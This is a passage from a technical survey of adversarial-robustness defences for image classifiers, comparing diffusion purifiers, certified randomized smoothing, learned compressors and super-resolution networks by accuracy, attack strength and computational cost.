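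This denoiser has usable gradients, like the guided denoiser that PGD defeated, but it only has to remove noise that the defender added. The defender knows the distribution of that noise and can train the denoiser on as much of it as needed. If the denoiser removes the noise poorly, the classifier gives fewer copies the same label and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

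### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. For a chosen σ, they found the time t at which the diffusion process has the same ratio of noise to image as the noisy copy. They multiplied the copy by √α(t), ran the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and classified the estimate. For ImageNet they used BEiT, a large classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. Neither network needed further training.

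Certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, about 22 and 17 percentage points above the results of Cohen and colleagues. Part of this gain comes from using a much stronger classifier. Clean accuracy (at radius zero) fell as the noise increased, from 82.8% with σ = 0.25 to 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0.

Carlini and colleagues also found that a denoiser works better when it is trained on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate when the images were cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% accurate when the denoiser was trained on the full range.

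### One step or many?

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate when the diffusion model removed the noise in a single step instead of the usual many steps. They argue that the first step already has all the information about the original image that survives in the noisy copy. Each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information, and the model then has to fill in what was lost. In their examples with σ = 1.0, one step gave blurred but mostly faithful pictures, while many steps gave sharp pictures that contained invented detail and sometimes showed a different object.

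They tested this explanation with a deterministic procedure that takes 18 steps without adding noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, it raised the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet from 35.8% to 53.8%, and that of a vision transformer (ViT) from 50.8% to 54.0%. Taking many steps is therefore not harmful in itself, which supports their view that the fresh noise causes the harm. The Wide-ResNet may have gained more because it is less robust to blur. These figures measure accuracy on denoised images, not certified accuracy. The procedure also calls the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

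Another remedy is to keep the random steps and repeat them. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) runs a ten-step denoising process 40 times on each noisy copy and takes the most common of the 40 resulting labels as that copy's vote. Adding steps raised certified accuracy with this voting but lowered it with a single run per copy.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) explains that the inner vote strengthens agreement on images that the system usually gets right, which increases their radius. In its ImageNet tests, increasing the inner votes from one to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. A likely reason for the drop is that voting also strengthens agreement on a wrong label when most runs make the same mistake.

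DensePure's method takes a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies, 40 runs per copy and ten steps per run takes four million calls to the diffusion model.

### Cheaper and stronger certificates

In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a single denoising step for 10,000 copies of one ImageNet image took 553 seconds in total, while classification with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds. They therefore denoise each copy only once, make several versions of the result by adding a little fresh noise, and average the classifier's confidence over these versions. The classifier must be trained on noisy images, so this method loses the advantage of using an ordinary classifier.

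Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues also retrain the classifier in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). A denoised copy equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the diffusion model's noise estimate. They use gradients to find noise for which this error most disrupts classification, then train the classifier on the resulting images.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at different l2 radii. BEiT without a denoiser is a baseline from Zhang and colleagues, who trained it on noisy images.

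| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| BEiT without a denoiser | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| DiffSmooth with BEiT | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
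| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last three rows are too close to rank. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so sampling error alone is nearly ten percentage points either way at most radii. Xiao and colleagues tested 500 images. When they reran the method of Carlini and colleagues, they got 47.0% at a radius of 1.5, compared with the published 38.1%. DensePure beats this rerun by about 4 to 11 points. DiffSmooth comes within about five points of DensePure at every radius while making one denoising call per copy instead of 400.

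BEiT trained on noisy images does about as well without a denoiser as off-the-shelf BEiT does with a diffusion model denoising its inputs. The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions used different image sizes, but it suggests that a denoiser is useful mainly because it saves retraining the classifier. DiffSmooth does better than either by combining a denoiser with a noise-trained classifier.

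*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then to label noisy images directly, without a separate denoiser. On ImageNet, the network's certified accuracy was on average 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, and it needed about 85 times less computation.

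Each row of the table also combines results from systems with different noise levels, and each figure is usually the best of three. With σ = 0.25, the system of Carlini and colleagues certifies 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0, which is above the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify at that noise level. With σ = 1.0, it certifies 29.5% at a radius of 2.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5.

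*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level, σ, separately for each image and reports strong results at both small and large radii. It still uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Its certificate must account for an attacker who tries to change the chosen σ, because the original randomized smoothing theorem assumes that σ stays the same.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold. It approximates the classifier near each image by a linear function and calculates how noise passes through that function. On CIFAR-10 it reports 86.1% certified accuracy for an l1 budget of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method. An l1 budget limits the total size of the changes to the pixel values. However, the proof by Cohen and colleagues requires a true lower limit on the top label's share of the votes, and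 a linear approximation provides one only if its error has a known bound.

### How large is the guaranteed region?

The l2 radii in the table are small compared with the l-infinity budgets in most attack tests. If an attacker changes each of an image's n colour values by at most e, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most

e · √n

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers every perturbation that changes each value by at most 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255, which is a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The largest radius in the table, 3.0, guarantees only about 2/255 per value. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1.

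Certifying a radius of 6.1 with 10,000 copies would take noise with σ of at least 1.9, even if every copy got the right label. Carlini and colleagues' system already labels only 60% of clean images correctly at σ = 1.0, so a useful guarantee at 4/255 looks out of reach for this method.

An l2 certificate covers some changes that an l-infinity budget forbids. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 covers changing 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or ten pixels by 80. Kassis and colleagues nevertheless leave certified purifiers out of their tests, because the guarantees cover only small l2 changes and require thousands of samples per input. They point out that a change can lie outside the certified radius and still be imperceptible.

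The gap is smaller for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 1.75 covers every attack that changes each value by at most 8/255. Zhang and colleagues certified 27.0% of test images at that radius, using DiffSmooth with a classifier trained on both noise and attacks. No attack within 8/255 can push accuracy below 27.0%, apart from the small statistical risk in each certificate. But the system labelled only 49.8% of clean images correctly, and the same kind of classifier reached a certified accuracy of 23.6% without a denoiser.

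## What do these models do to the picture?

Noise, compression and shrinking all destroy part of an image, and a restoration model estimates what was lost. Models do this in different ways, and each way damages the image differently, even if nobody has attacked it.

### A pixel that is either black or white

Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be −1 (black) or +1 (white), and the damaged image gives no clue which. If a restorer returns the value a, its expected squared error is

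½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1

The least-squares answer is a = 0, a mid-grey, with a squared error of 1. But this pixel is never grey in a real image, so a restorer whose output looks like real images has to return −1 half the time and +1 half the time. Half of its answers are right, with a squared error of 0, and half are wrong, with a squared error of 4, which gives an expected squared error of 2.

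A model can compromise by returning −c or +c at random, with c between 0 and 1. The expected error is then 1 + c², so a larger c makes the pixel look more real but less accurate on average.

Blau and Michaeli proved in 2018 that restoration in general involves this perception-distortion tradeoff. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) defines distortion as the average difference between a restored image and its original. Realism measures how closely the restored images as a group match the distribution of real ones, so a flawless photograph of the wrong animal can still count as realistic.

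Grey pixels and invented pixels can both mislead a classifier. Grey pixels are unlike anything in its training data, while invented pixels look familiar but may belong to the wrong class. A wrong guess does little harm in the background. In a marking that separates two species, grey is safer than a wrong guess because the classifier can still use the rest of the picture.

### Blur, invention, lost detail and variation

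Training on squared error causes blur. Suppose an edge between black (−1) and white (1) is equally likely to lie at any of four neighbouring positions. A model that minimises squared error averages the four sharp pictures, which turns the edge into a soft ramp with values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Denoisers that run once, including the one-step diffusion denoisers in certified defences, tend to blur edges in this way.

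Generative restorers invent texture because they learn to produce realistic images. For example, compression may discard the exact pattern of leaves on a tree, and the model then generates plausible leaves to replace it. These leaves may be sharper than those in a least-squares restoration but further from the original.

Resizing loses small detail. The diffusion model that most ImageNet purifiers use works on images 256 pixels square, so a larger photograph has to be shrunk first. Reducing a photograph from 1,024 pixels across to 256 can average each four-by-four block into one pixel. If the photograph contains black and white stripes two pixels wide, every block is half black and half white, and the stripes become plain grey. A bare grey wall would produce the same pixels, so a super-resolution network can only leave the area flat or add made-up detail.

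Restorers that use randomness also give different outputs for the same input. Räber and colleagues show three outputs of a diffusion purifier for one photograph, with large visible differences between them. A deterministic model can also add texture that wasn't in the original, but it adds the same texture every time it processes the same input.

Some purifiers are designed to increase this variation, because it makes attacks harder. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) changed how much of the noise a diffusion purifier redraws at each step. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose steadily as the purifier redrew more of the noise. They then had to guide the output back towards the input, because that much randomness can also change how the classifier labels a clean image.

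### How much accuracy does the damage cost?

The table shows how clean accuracy falls as DiffPure adds more noise. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Lee and Kim, and the ImageNet figures come from *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset and classifier | Noise level t* | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 90.1% |
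| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 0.075 | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 0.1 | 90.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 74.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 72.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.4 | 61.7% |

Without a purifier, the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier is about 96% accurate. On ImageNet, raising t* from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point, but raising it to 0.4 lowers it by another eleven. Robust accuracy in the same test rose from 40.6% to 48.2% and then fell to 41.7%, so at t* = 0.4 the extra noise interfered with the classifier more than with the attack.

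The trend is more reliable than the exact accuracy figures. Nie and colleagues had reported 67.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet with less noise (t* = 0.15), and each group tested only a few hundred images. Using fewer diffusion steps may also affect accuracy. Lee and Kim limited the purifier to ten calls to the diffusion model at t* = 0.2, and measured 64.8% clean accuracy after one purification and 59.1% after two.

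Much of the accuracy lost at high noise is due to variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.2, combining the results of 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and left robust accuracy about the same. Combining runs would have gained nothing if every run had blurred the picture in the same way. Invented details differ from run to run, so the mistakes they cause tend to cancel out.

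Restoring a picture can change the label a classifier gives it without making the picture look wrong. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog that the classifier labels a frog after DiffPure runs at its usual noise level (t* = 0.1). When DiffPure runs at t* = 0.06 instead, the classifier labels the picture a dog. They note that pictures restored at different noise levels may look the same to a person.

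Measures of picture quality can also disagree. *MANI-Pure* compares purified CIFAR-10 images with the clean originals using SSIM, which measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images. Attacked images score 0.82 and DiffPure's output scores 0.83. The output of Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier scores 0.80, so by this measure it is less like the originals than the attacked images are.

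Purification improves the LPIPS score, where lower is better, from 0.44 for attacked images to 0.21 and 0.26 for the outputs of the same two purifiers. But LPIPS may exaggerate the benefit, because it relies on neural-network features, which an attack on a classifier may disturb more than it changes how the picture looks to a person.

### Adapting the noise to the image

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every pixel of every image. Several later purifiers are designed to preserve more of the picture by adding less noise where less should be enough.

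**Sample-specific noise injection (SSNI)** chooses a noise level for each image. Sun and colleagues found that the score, which points towards more probable images, tends to be longer for attacked images than for clean ones, and that it grows with the size of the perturbation. They average the score over a range of low noise levels, take the length s of the result, and set the noise level to

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(s − μ)/τ))

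Here μ is the mean of s over 5,000 clean images, τ controls how sharply the noise level responds to s, and b raises the maximum noise level above the usual t*. If t* is 100 steps, b is 0 and τ is 20 (the value used in the paper), an image with s equal to μ gets 50 steps of noise, and one with s 40 above μ gets 88.

Adding SSNI to DiffPure on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 89.7% to 93.3%. Robust accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 48.6%, which is within the variation between runs, so on this dataset SSNI mainly reduces the damage DiffPure does to clean images. On ImageNet, SSNI raised clean accuracy by about two points and robust accuracy by about three.

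An attacker may be able to exploit the rule by finding a perturbation that fools the classifier and keeps s low, so that the purifier adds less noise. A stronger test would use an attack that optimises for both goals.

**Divide-and-Conquer** varies the noise within an image. Pei and colleagues reason that a perturbation does most harm in the regions that most influence the classifier, so their purifier adds more noise there:

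1. Run the classifier on the incoming image and record where each of its main blocks responds strongly.
2. Mark every pixel that exceeds a threshold in any of these maps.
3. Add heavy noise to the marked pixels and light noise to the rest. The best CIFAR-10 settings were t* = 0.2 and 0.05.
4. Denoise the marked pixels until their noise matches the rest, using the lightly damaged surroundings as a guide.
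5. Denoise the whole image together.

Step 4 can fill a region with texture that matches its surroundings but makes no sense as part of the object. To prevent this, the purifier repeatedly adds several steps' worth of noise and removes it in a single jump, which makes the filled region fit the rest of the picture better.

The method can damage the object itself, because the regions that most influence the classifier often contain it. Clean accuracy still reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on ImageNet, presumably because the light noise elsewhere preserves enough context to rebuild the object.

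**MANI-Pure** tries to target the noise by frequency. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail, and *MANI-Pure* finds that perturbations differ from clean images mostly at high frequencies. It divides the image's frequencies into eight bands and measures the average strength M of each. The weight of a band is

w = 1 / (M^γ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and γ controls how strongly the rule favours weak bands. The method converts the weights into a map with one value per pixel, and multiplies random noise by that map.

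As written, this last step does not target high frequencies as its designers intend. If the noise is independent in each pixel, multiplying it by a fixed map changes where in the image it is strong, but its expected power stays equal at every frequency. To target high frequencies, the method would have to weight the noise before converting it back to pixels.

During denoising, MANI-Pure also uses an existing method called FreqPure. At each step, FreqPure copies the strength of the low frequencies from the incoming image and keeps their phases, which determine where shapes appear, close to those in that image. This makes broad shapes very likely to survive.

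FreqPure accounts for most of the improvement. The adaptive noise alone raised clean accuracy from DiffPure's 86.5% to 87.3%, FreqPure alone raised it to 91.8%, and the two together raised it to 94.1%. However, FreqPure also preserves any low-frequency part of a perturbation, so the smooth attack that reduced DiffPure to 0% on ImageNet would be a natural test.

The table compares the published gains and the attacks used to measure them. All the attacks are PGD with EOT, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and apparently 4/255 on ImageNet.

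| Method | Dataset and comparison | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSNI | CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.7% → 93.3% | 48.0% → 48.6% | 200 |
| SSNI | ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.2% → 70.3% | 30.3% → 33.7% | 20 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.2% → 93.2% | 55.8% → 59.4% | 200 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | ImageNet, DiffPure at t* = 0.2 | 74.0% → 74.5% | 40.6% → 60.1% | 20 |
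| MANI-Pure | CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 86.5% → 94.1% | 85.6% → 91.0% | 10 |

Pei and colleagues label their ImageNet test as 8/255, but their figures for adversarially trained networks match those Lee and Kim measured at 4/255. Their CIFAR-10 table also gives DiffPure a robust accuracy of 56.8%, where Lee and Kim measured 46.8%. The 56.8% looks like a copying error, and *MANI-Pure* repeats it.

MANI-Pure's robust accuracy is the least informative figure in the table. Its main tests use CLIP, a classifier that learned to match pictures with captions, and an attack that lowers even DiffPure's accuracy by only one percentage point. The 200-step attacks on ordinary classifiers cut DiffPure's accuracy to about half.

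Divide-and-Conquer was tested against a better attack, but it uses a threshold to choose its marked pixels. An attacker who applied BPDA to that threshold could learn to move the heavy noise away from the perturbation. The attack on ImageNet also ran for only 20 steps, so the gain of almost 20 points there needs a harder test.

### Does a more realistic picture resist attack better?

If a purifier must choose between a blurred picture and an invented one, the invented one might be safer as well as sharper. Räber and colleagues tested this with image compressors. Each compressor encodes an image in a small number of bits and rebuilds it, and the classifier receives the rebuilt copy. The training loss of a learned compressor has the form

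L = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

where the rate is the number of bits. Raising β makes the compressor rebuild more convincing detail at the cost of accuracy in individual pixels.

JPEG, Hyperprior and ELIC aim for low distortion. HiFiC is also trained for realism. MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable setting, β, that lets the same network produce a plainer or a more realistic version of an image. This makes them the best models for testing the effect of realism on its own.

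The attacks on these compressors included:

- PGD with exact gradients through the compressor and classifier;
- BPDA with the identity as the stand-in for the compressor;
- BPDA with a U-net that had learned to imitate the compressor;
- an attack that ignored the classifier and made the compressor distort the image as much as possible;
- PGD that took its gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting.

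The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the most effective attack on each compressor at 4/255. MRIC was tested only against the PGD-based attacks.

| Compressor | Clean accuracy | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 1.0% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 16.4% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 26.7% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 39.0% |
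| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 34.5% |

The Hyperprior results show why the range of attacks matters. PGD with exact gradients did not lower its accuracy, and replacing the gradient with random numbers had about the same effect. Attacking with the U-net stand-in reduced accuracy to 1.0%, so Hyperprior had only been masking its gradient.

For both adjustable compressors, the more realistic setting was more robust. But most of the attacks used only ten steps. With 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy fell to 19.2% for high-realism CRDR and 7.7% for low-realism CRDR. Realism still helped, but the 34.5% in the table greatly overstates how much protection it gave.

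Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a defence harder to attack for reasons other than masking gradients. As evidence, they plotted the loss around attacked images and found the surface about equally rough at both settings. But it was about six times as rough as for the classifier alone, so both settings may mask the gradient to some extent.

Realistic images are easier to classify even without an attack, which is a simpler explanation for part of the benefit. High realism raised CRDR's clean accuracy by about 16 percentage points, but its accuracy after the 400-step attack by only 11.5 points. The difference in clean accuracy may not explain everything, though, because CRDR kept 31% of its clean accuracy after the attack at high realism and 17% at low realism.

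Comparing separate compressors weakens the case for realism. HiFiC and ELIC have similar clean accuracy, but HiFiC, which is trained for realism, did worse under attack. Räber and colleagues also tried high-realism CRDR with 11 adversarially trained classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of all of them by about four to six percentage points at 4/255.

The pixel example suggests that realism could even help an attacker. Suppose the damaged image gives a faint clue to the pixel's value. A deterministic restorer that returns only −1 or +1 must switch between them at some point, and an attacker who pushes the clue past that point changes the output by 2. The least-squares restorer changes its grey gradually. A restorer that picks −1 or +1 at random also responds gradually, because the push changes only the odds of each value.

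All the learned compressors in these tests are deterministic, so an attacker can steer the texture they generate. In the examples from *Keep It Real*, attacks on high-realism CRDR changed this texture, but the rebuilt images still looked realistic to people. Kassis and colleagues argue that attacks on diffusion purifiers force the output away from natural images. Attacks on these compressors may not need to do so, because a picture can look natural and still be misclassified.

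Diffusion purifiers produce realistic images and make random choices, which makes them harder to attack. Räber and colleagues attacked Lee and Kim's purifier on only 100 ImageNet images, using gradients from a U-net they had trained to imitate it. Accuracy was 69% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and 68% on clean images, so the attack had no effect. They suspect the U-net could not imitate a purifier whose outputs vary so much.

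They then weakened the purifier to nine denoising steps, few enough to compute the full gradient, and ran PGD with EOT at 8/255. They started with 64 images that the system labelled correctly and checked every image after each of 100 attack steps. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack and was 21.9% at its lowest. Nine of the 64 images (14.1%) kept the correct label at every step.

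The 14.1% is a worst-case figure for a weakened defence, and like DiffPure's 17.2% on CIFAR-10, it reflects both the purifier's own mistakes and the attacker's successes. The average of 28.1% is easier to compare with other results. It corresponds to about 20% on all images after allowing for the purifier's 70.7% clean accuracy, compared with 8.9% for high-realism CRDR after 100 PGD steps at the same budget. That difference could come from the diffusion model's randomness as easily as from its realism, and its size is very uncertain with only 64 images.

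## How much computation do these defences need?

A purifier runs on every image that reaches the classifier, attacked or not, so the computation it uses matters as well as the damage it does. An undefended classifier needs one network pass per image, while a diffusion purifier can need more than a thousand.

### Draws, steps and network passes

Suppose a defender combines K draws, each with S denoising steps. If one pass through the denoiser costs c_d and one pass through the classifier costs c_f, a single label costs

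K · (S · c_d + c_f)

DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps on a CIFAR-10 image, so a majority vote over ten draws needs 1,000 denoiser passes and ten classifier passes. GDMP purifies a CIFAR-10 image in four rounds of 36 steps, or 144 steps in total. A super-resolution defence runs its model once and the classifier once. A certificate with one-step denoising needs 10,000 draws, each with one denoiser pass and one classifier pass.

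Some purifiers need extra computation at each step. The purifier in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* computes a gradient of the classifier's confidence every time it denoises, so it takes longer than DiffPure.

A GPU can process the draws in parallel because they don't depend on each other, but the steps must run in order because each starts from the output of the last. Kassis and colleagues timed purification on an A100, a data-centre GPU, with 40 GB of memory. A CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds with one draw, 6.5 seconds with ten and 26.5 seconds with 128. One small image leaves most of the GPU idle, so nine more draws add little time. An ImageNet photograph uses more of the GPU, and eight draws took 25 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for one.

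Running draws in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. On a busy server, the GPU capacity they use would otherwise process other people's images. With 128 draws running at once, each takes about 0.21 seconds of GPU time, so a ten-draw vote takes about 2.1 seconds. A service that labels a million CIFAR-sized images a day would need about 24 of these GPUs running continuously for purification alone.

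### A super-resolution network with 10,608 weights

A super-resolution defence takes only one step, but that step can require a lot of computation. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. EDSR has 42 million weights and needs 3,400 billion operations to enlarge an image from 299 pixels square to 598. MobileNet-V2, the smallest classifier they tested, needs about 0.3 billion for an image of its usual size, so EDSR needs more than 11,000 times as many operations as the network it protects. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion, and EDSR needs over 800 times that.

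Bhardwaj and colleagues asked whether a tiny network would protect a classifier equally well. They used SESR, a family of networks that are large during training and small afterwards. During training, each layer consists of two linear layers, A and B. A widens the data to many channels and B narrows it again. There is no non-linear function between them, so B(Ax) equals (BA)x, and after training the two can be multiplied into a single small layer with the same output. The smallest version, SESR-M2, has 10,608 weights after merging and needs 0.95 billion operations.

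The table shows accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under PGD at 8/255, when the attacker did not know about the purifier. Every defence in the table also uses JPEG compression and the wavelet filter. PSNR measures image quality and rises as an enlarged image gets closer to a real high-resolution one.

| Enlargement | Operations | Image quality | MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
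| No defence | – | – | 6.0% | 17.1% | 10.2% |
| Copying pixels | Almost none | – | 15.9% | 31.5% | 69.2% |
| SESR-M2 | 0.95 billion | 33.3 dB | 34.7% | 49.7% | 69.5% |
| FSRCNN | 5.8 billion | 32.9 dB | 35.0% | 49.8% | 69.9% |
| SESR-XL | 10.1 billion | 34.1 dB | 33.7% | 49.0% | 69.5% |
| EDSR-base | 106 billion | 34.6 dB | 33.4% | 48.7% | 69.6% |
| EDSR | 3,400 billion | 35.0 dB | 32.5% | 46.4% | 69.6% |

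SESR-M2 needs about 3,600 times less computation than EDSR and protects the classifiers at least as well. The JPEG step is part of the reason it matches EDSR. Without that step, ResNet-50 kept 44.9% accuracy with SESR-M2 and 46.7% with EDSR. Adding it raised accuracy by almost five points with SESR-M2 but did not raise it with EDSR.

These results count against the manifold explanation. If super-resolution worked by moving images back to the natural-image manifold, a network that models natural images better should protect better. EDSR reconstructs real photographs with a squared error about a third lower than SESR-M2's, yet it gives the least protection of the five networks on two of the three classifiers. SESR-M2 also computes each output pixel from a patch only 13 pixels wide, because it has two 3×3 layers between two 5×5 layers. A patch that size can contain an edge or some texture but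 rarely an object.

EDSR reconstructs patches more accurately than SESR-M2 but works no better as a defence. SESR-M2 might work because small patches of natural images have a manifold of their own, which 10,608 weights are enough to learn, but that doesn't explain why EDSR's greater accuracy doesn't help. On Inception-v3, even copying pixels does about as well as any network. The networks clearly beat copying on the other two classifiers, but copying leaves hard-edged blocks in the picture. Smooth interpolation would avoid these blocks without any learned weights and might close much of the gap, though Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test it.

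Enlarging the image also makes the classifier slower. MobileNet-V2 normally takes an image 224 pixels square and uses 0.3 billion operations. At 598 pixels square it uses 2.1 billion, an increase of about twice the number of operations in SESR-M2. Even with SESR-M2, the smallest network, the defended system therefore needs about ten times as many operations as the undefended one.

Bhardwaj and colleagues, who all worked for the chip designer Arm, used the company's performance estimator to predict speeds on the Ethos-U55, an Arm processor for very small devices. Classifying the enlarged image takes 46 milliseconds. SESR-M2 adds 20 milliseconds, which gives 15.1 images per second, while FSRCNN adds 144 milliseconds, which gives 5.3. These estimates leave out the JPEG and wavelet steps. EDSR would need over 13 seconds per image even if the processor ran at its full rated speed of half a trillion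 operations per second.

Fifteen images per second is fast enough for some cameras. But MobileNet-V2 with this defence is only 34.7% accurate against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does know about it can differentiate through SESR-M2 with as little computation as the defender needs to run it.

### How long does a diffusion purifier take?

Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure took 10.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, 190 times as long as the classifier alone, and 17.1 seconds per ImageNet image, 276 times as long as the classifier alone. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for real-time tasks.

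Some later purifiers are much faster because they replace the long denoising run with a short one. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds per image. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.1 seconds for OSCP, a purifier that denoises in a single step. The table gives times for one draw and the GPUs each paper lists.

| Purifier | Images | GPU | Seconds per image | Source |
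|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | CIFAR-10 | V100 | 10.6 | Nie and colleagues |
| DiffPure, 150 steps | ImageNet | V100 | 17.1 | Nie and colleagues |
| Diffusion purifier | CIFAR-10 | A100 | 5.3 | Kassis and colleagues |
| Diffusion purifier | ImageNet | A100 | 7 | Kassis and colleagues |
| DiffPure, 150 steps | ImageNet | F40 | 11 | Lei and colleagues |
| GDMP | ImageNet | F40 | 9 | Lei and colleagues |
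| OSCP, one step | ImageNet | F40 | 0.1 | Lei and colleagues |

The difference is larger for big images and high noise levels. With 500 steps, DiffPure takes about 12 minutes to purify a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, while OSCP takes half a second. OSCP always takes one step, so its time doesn't depend on the noise level.

### Getting from noise to image in one step

OSCP relies on consistency distillation, which trains a new network to jump straight to the end of a diffusion model's denoising path. The path here is the deterministic one, without fresh noise at each step. Every point on such a path leads to the same clean image, so the new network f should give the same answer at all of them. Each training step works as follows:

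1. Add noise to a clean image up to a time s, giving z_s.
2. Use the original diffusion model to move a short way back along the path, to an estimate ẑ_t at an earlier time t.
3. Adjust f so that its answer at z_s matches its answer at ẑ_t.

At a time close to zero, f has to return its input almost unchanged, because there is hardly any noise left to remove. This fixes its output at the clean end of the path. Training also makes f's outputs agree at neighbouring points, which extends the same output back to the noisy end. f therefore learns to remove all the noise in one pass.

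Lei and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compressed code instead of on pixels. The code for an image 512 pixels square has 48 times fewer numbers than the image, which saves more time. They also added adversarial perturbations to the training data. If z is the code of a clean image, ε is Gaussian noise and δ is a perturbation that makes a ResNet-50 err, the network trains on

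z*(t) = √α(t) · z + √(1 − α(t)) · (ε + δ)

The perturbation fades along with the noise as t approaches zero, so the path still ends at the clean image. OSCP also gives the network a map of the edges in the incoming image to preserve shapes.

These additions made little difference in the main tests. Under PGD at 4/255, a ready-made one-step model kept 72.4% accuracy and the full OSCP kept 75.0%. That gap is smaller than the sampling error on either figure, which is nearly four percentage points each way with 500 test images.

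Flow matching is another way to shorten the process. A flow model learns a velocity for each point, and following these velocities turns images from one set into images from another. If the paths are nearly straight, a few large steps are enough. *FlowPure* (2025) uses a flow that leads directly from attacked images to clean ones, without adding noise first. It can train on examples of particular attacks, but this makes it less independent of the attack than purification otherwise is.

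In a flow from attacked images to clean ones, the two ends are so close together that a network can achieve a small training error by barely changing its input. *FMVP* (2026), a flow-based purifier for video, calls this "lazy learning". FMVP hides random parts of the video so the network must rebuild them from the surroundings. It works best when it hides 50% to 60% of the input, and takes about 10 to 12 steps.

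### Does the protection survive the shortcut?

Lei and colleagues' main result is 74.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. They also report 73.0% for DiffPure under the same attack, but *DiffAttack* lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 28.1% with the same type of classifier and the same perturbation budget. The attack behind their main result therefore almost certainly targeted the classifier alone.

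Another test used an adaptive attack called Diff-PGD for ten steps at 8/255. With a ResNet-50 classifier, OSCP kept 59.0% accuracy and DiffPure kept 53.8%. With ViT-B, a vision transformer, they kept only 34.1% and 16.6%. On ResNet-50, Diff-PGD left DiffPure with nearly twice the accuracy that *DiffAttack* did, even though Diff-PGD had twice the perturbation budget. OSCP's 59.0% is therefore a very loose upper bound on its robust accuracy.

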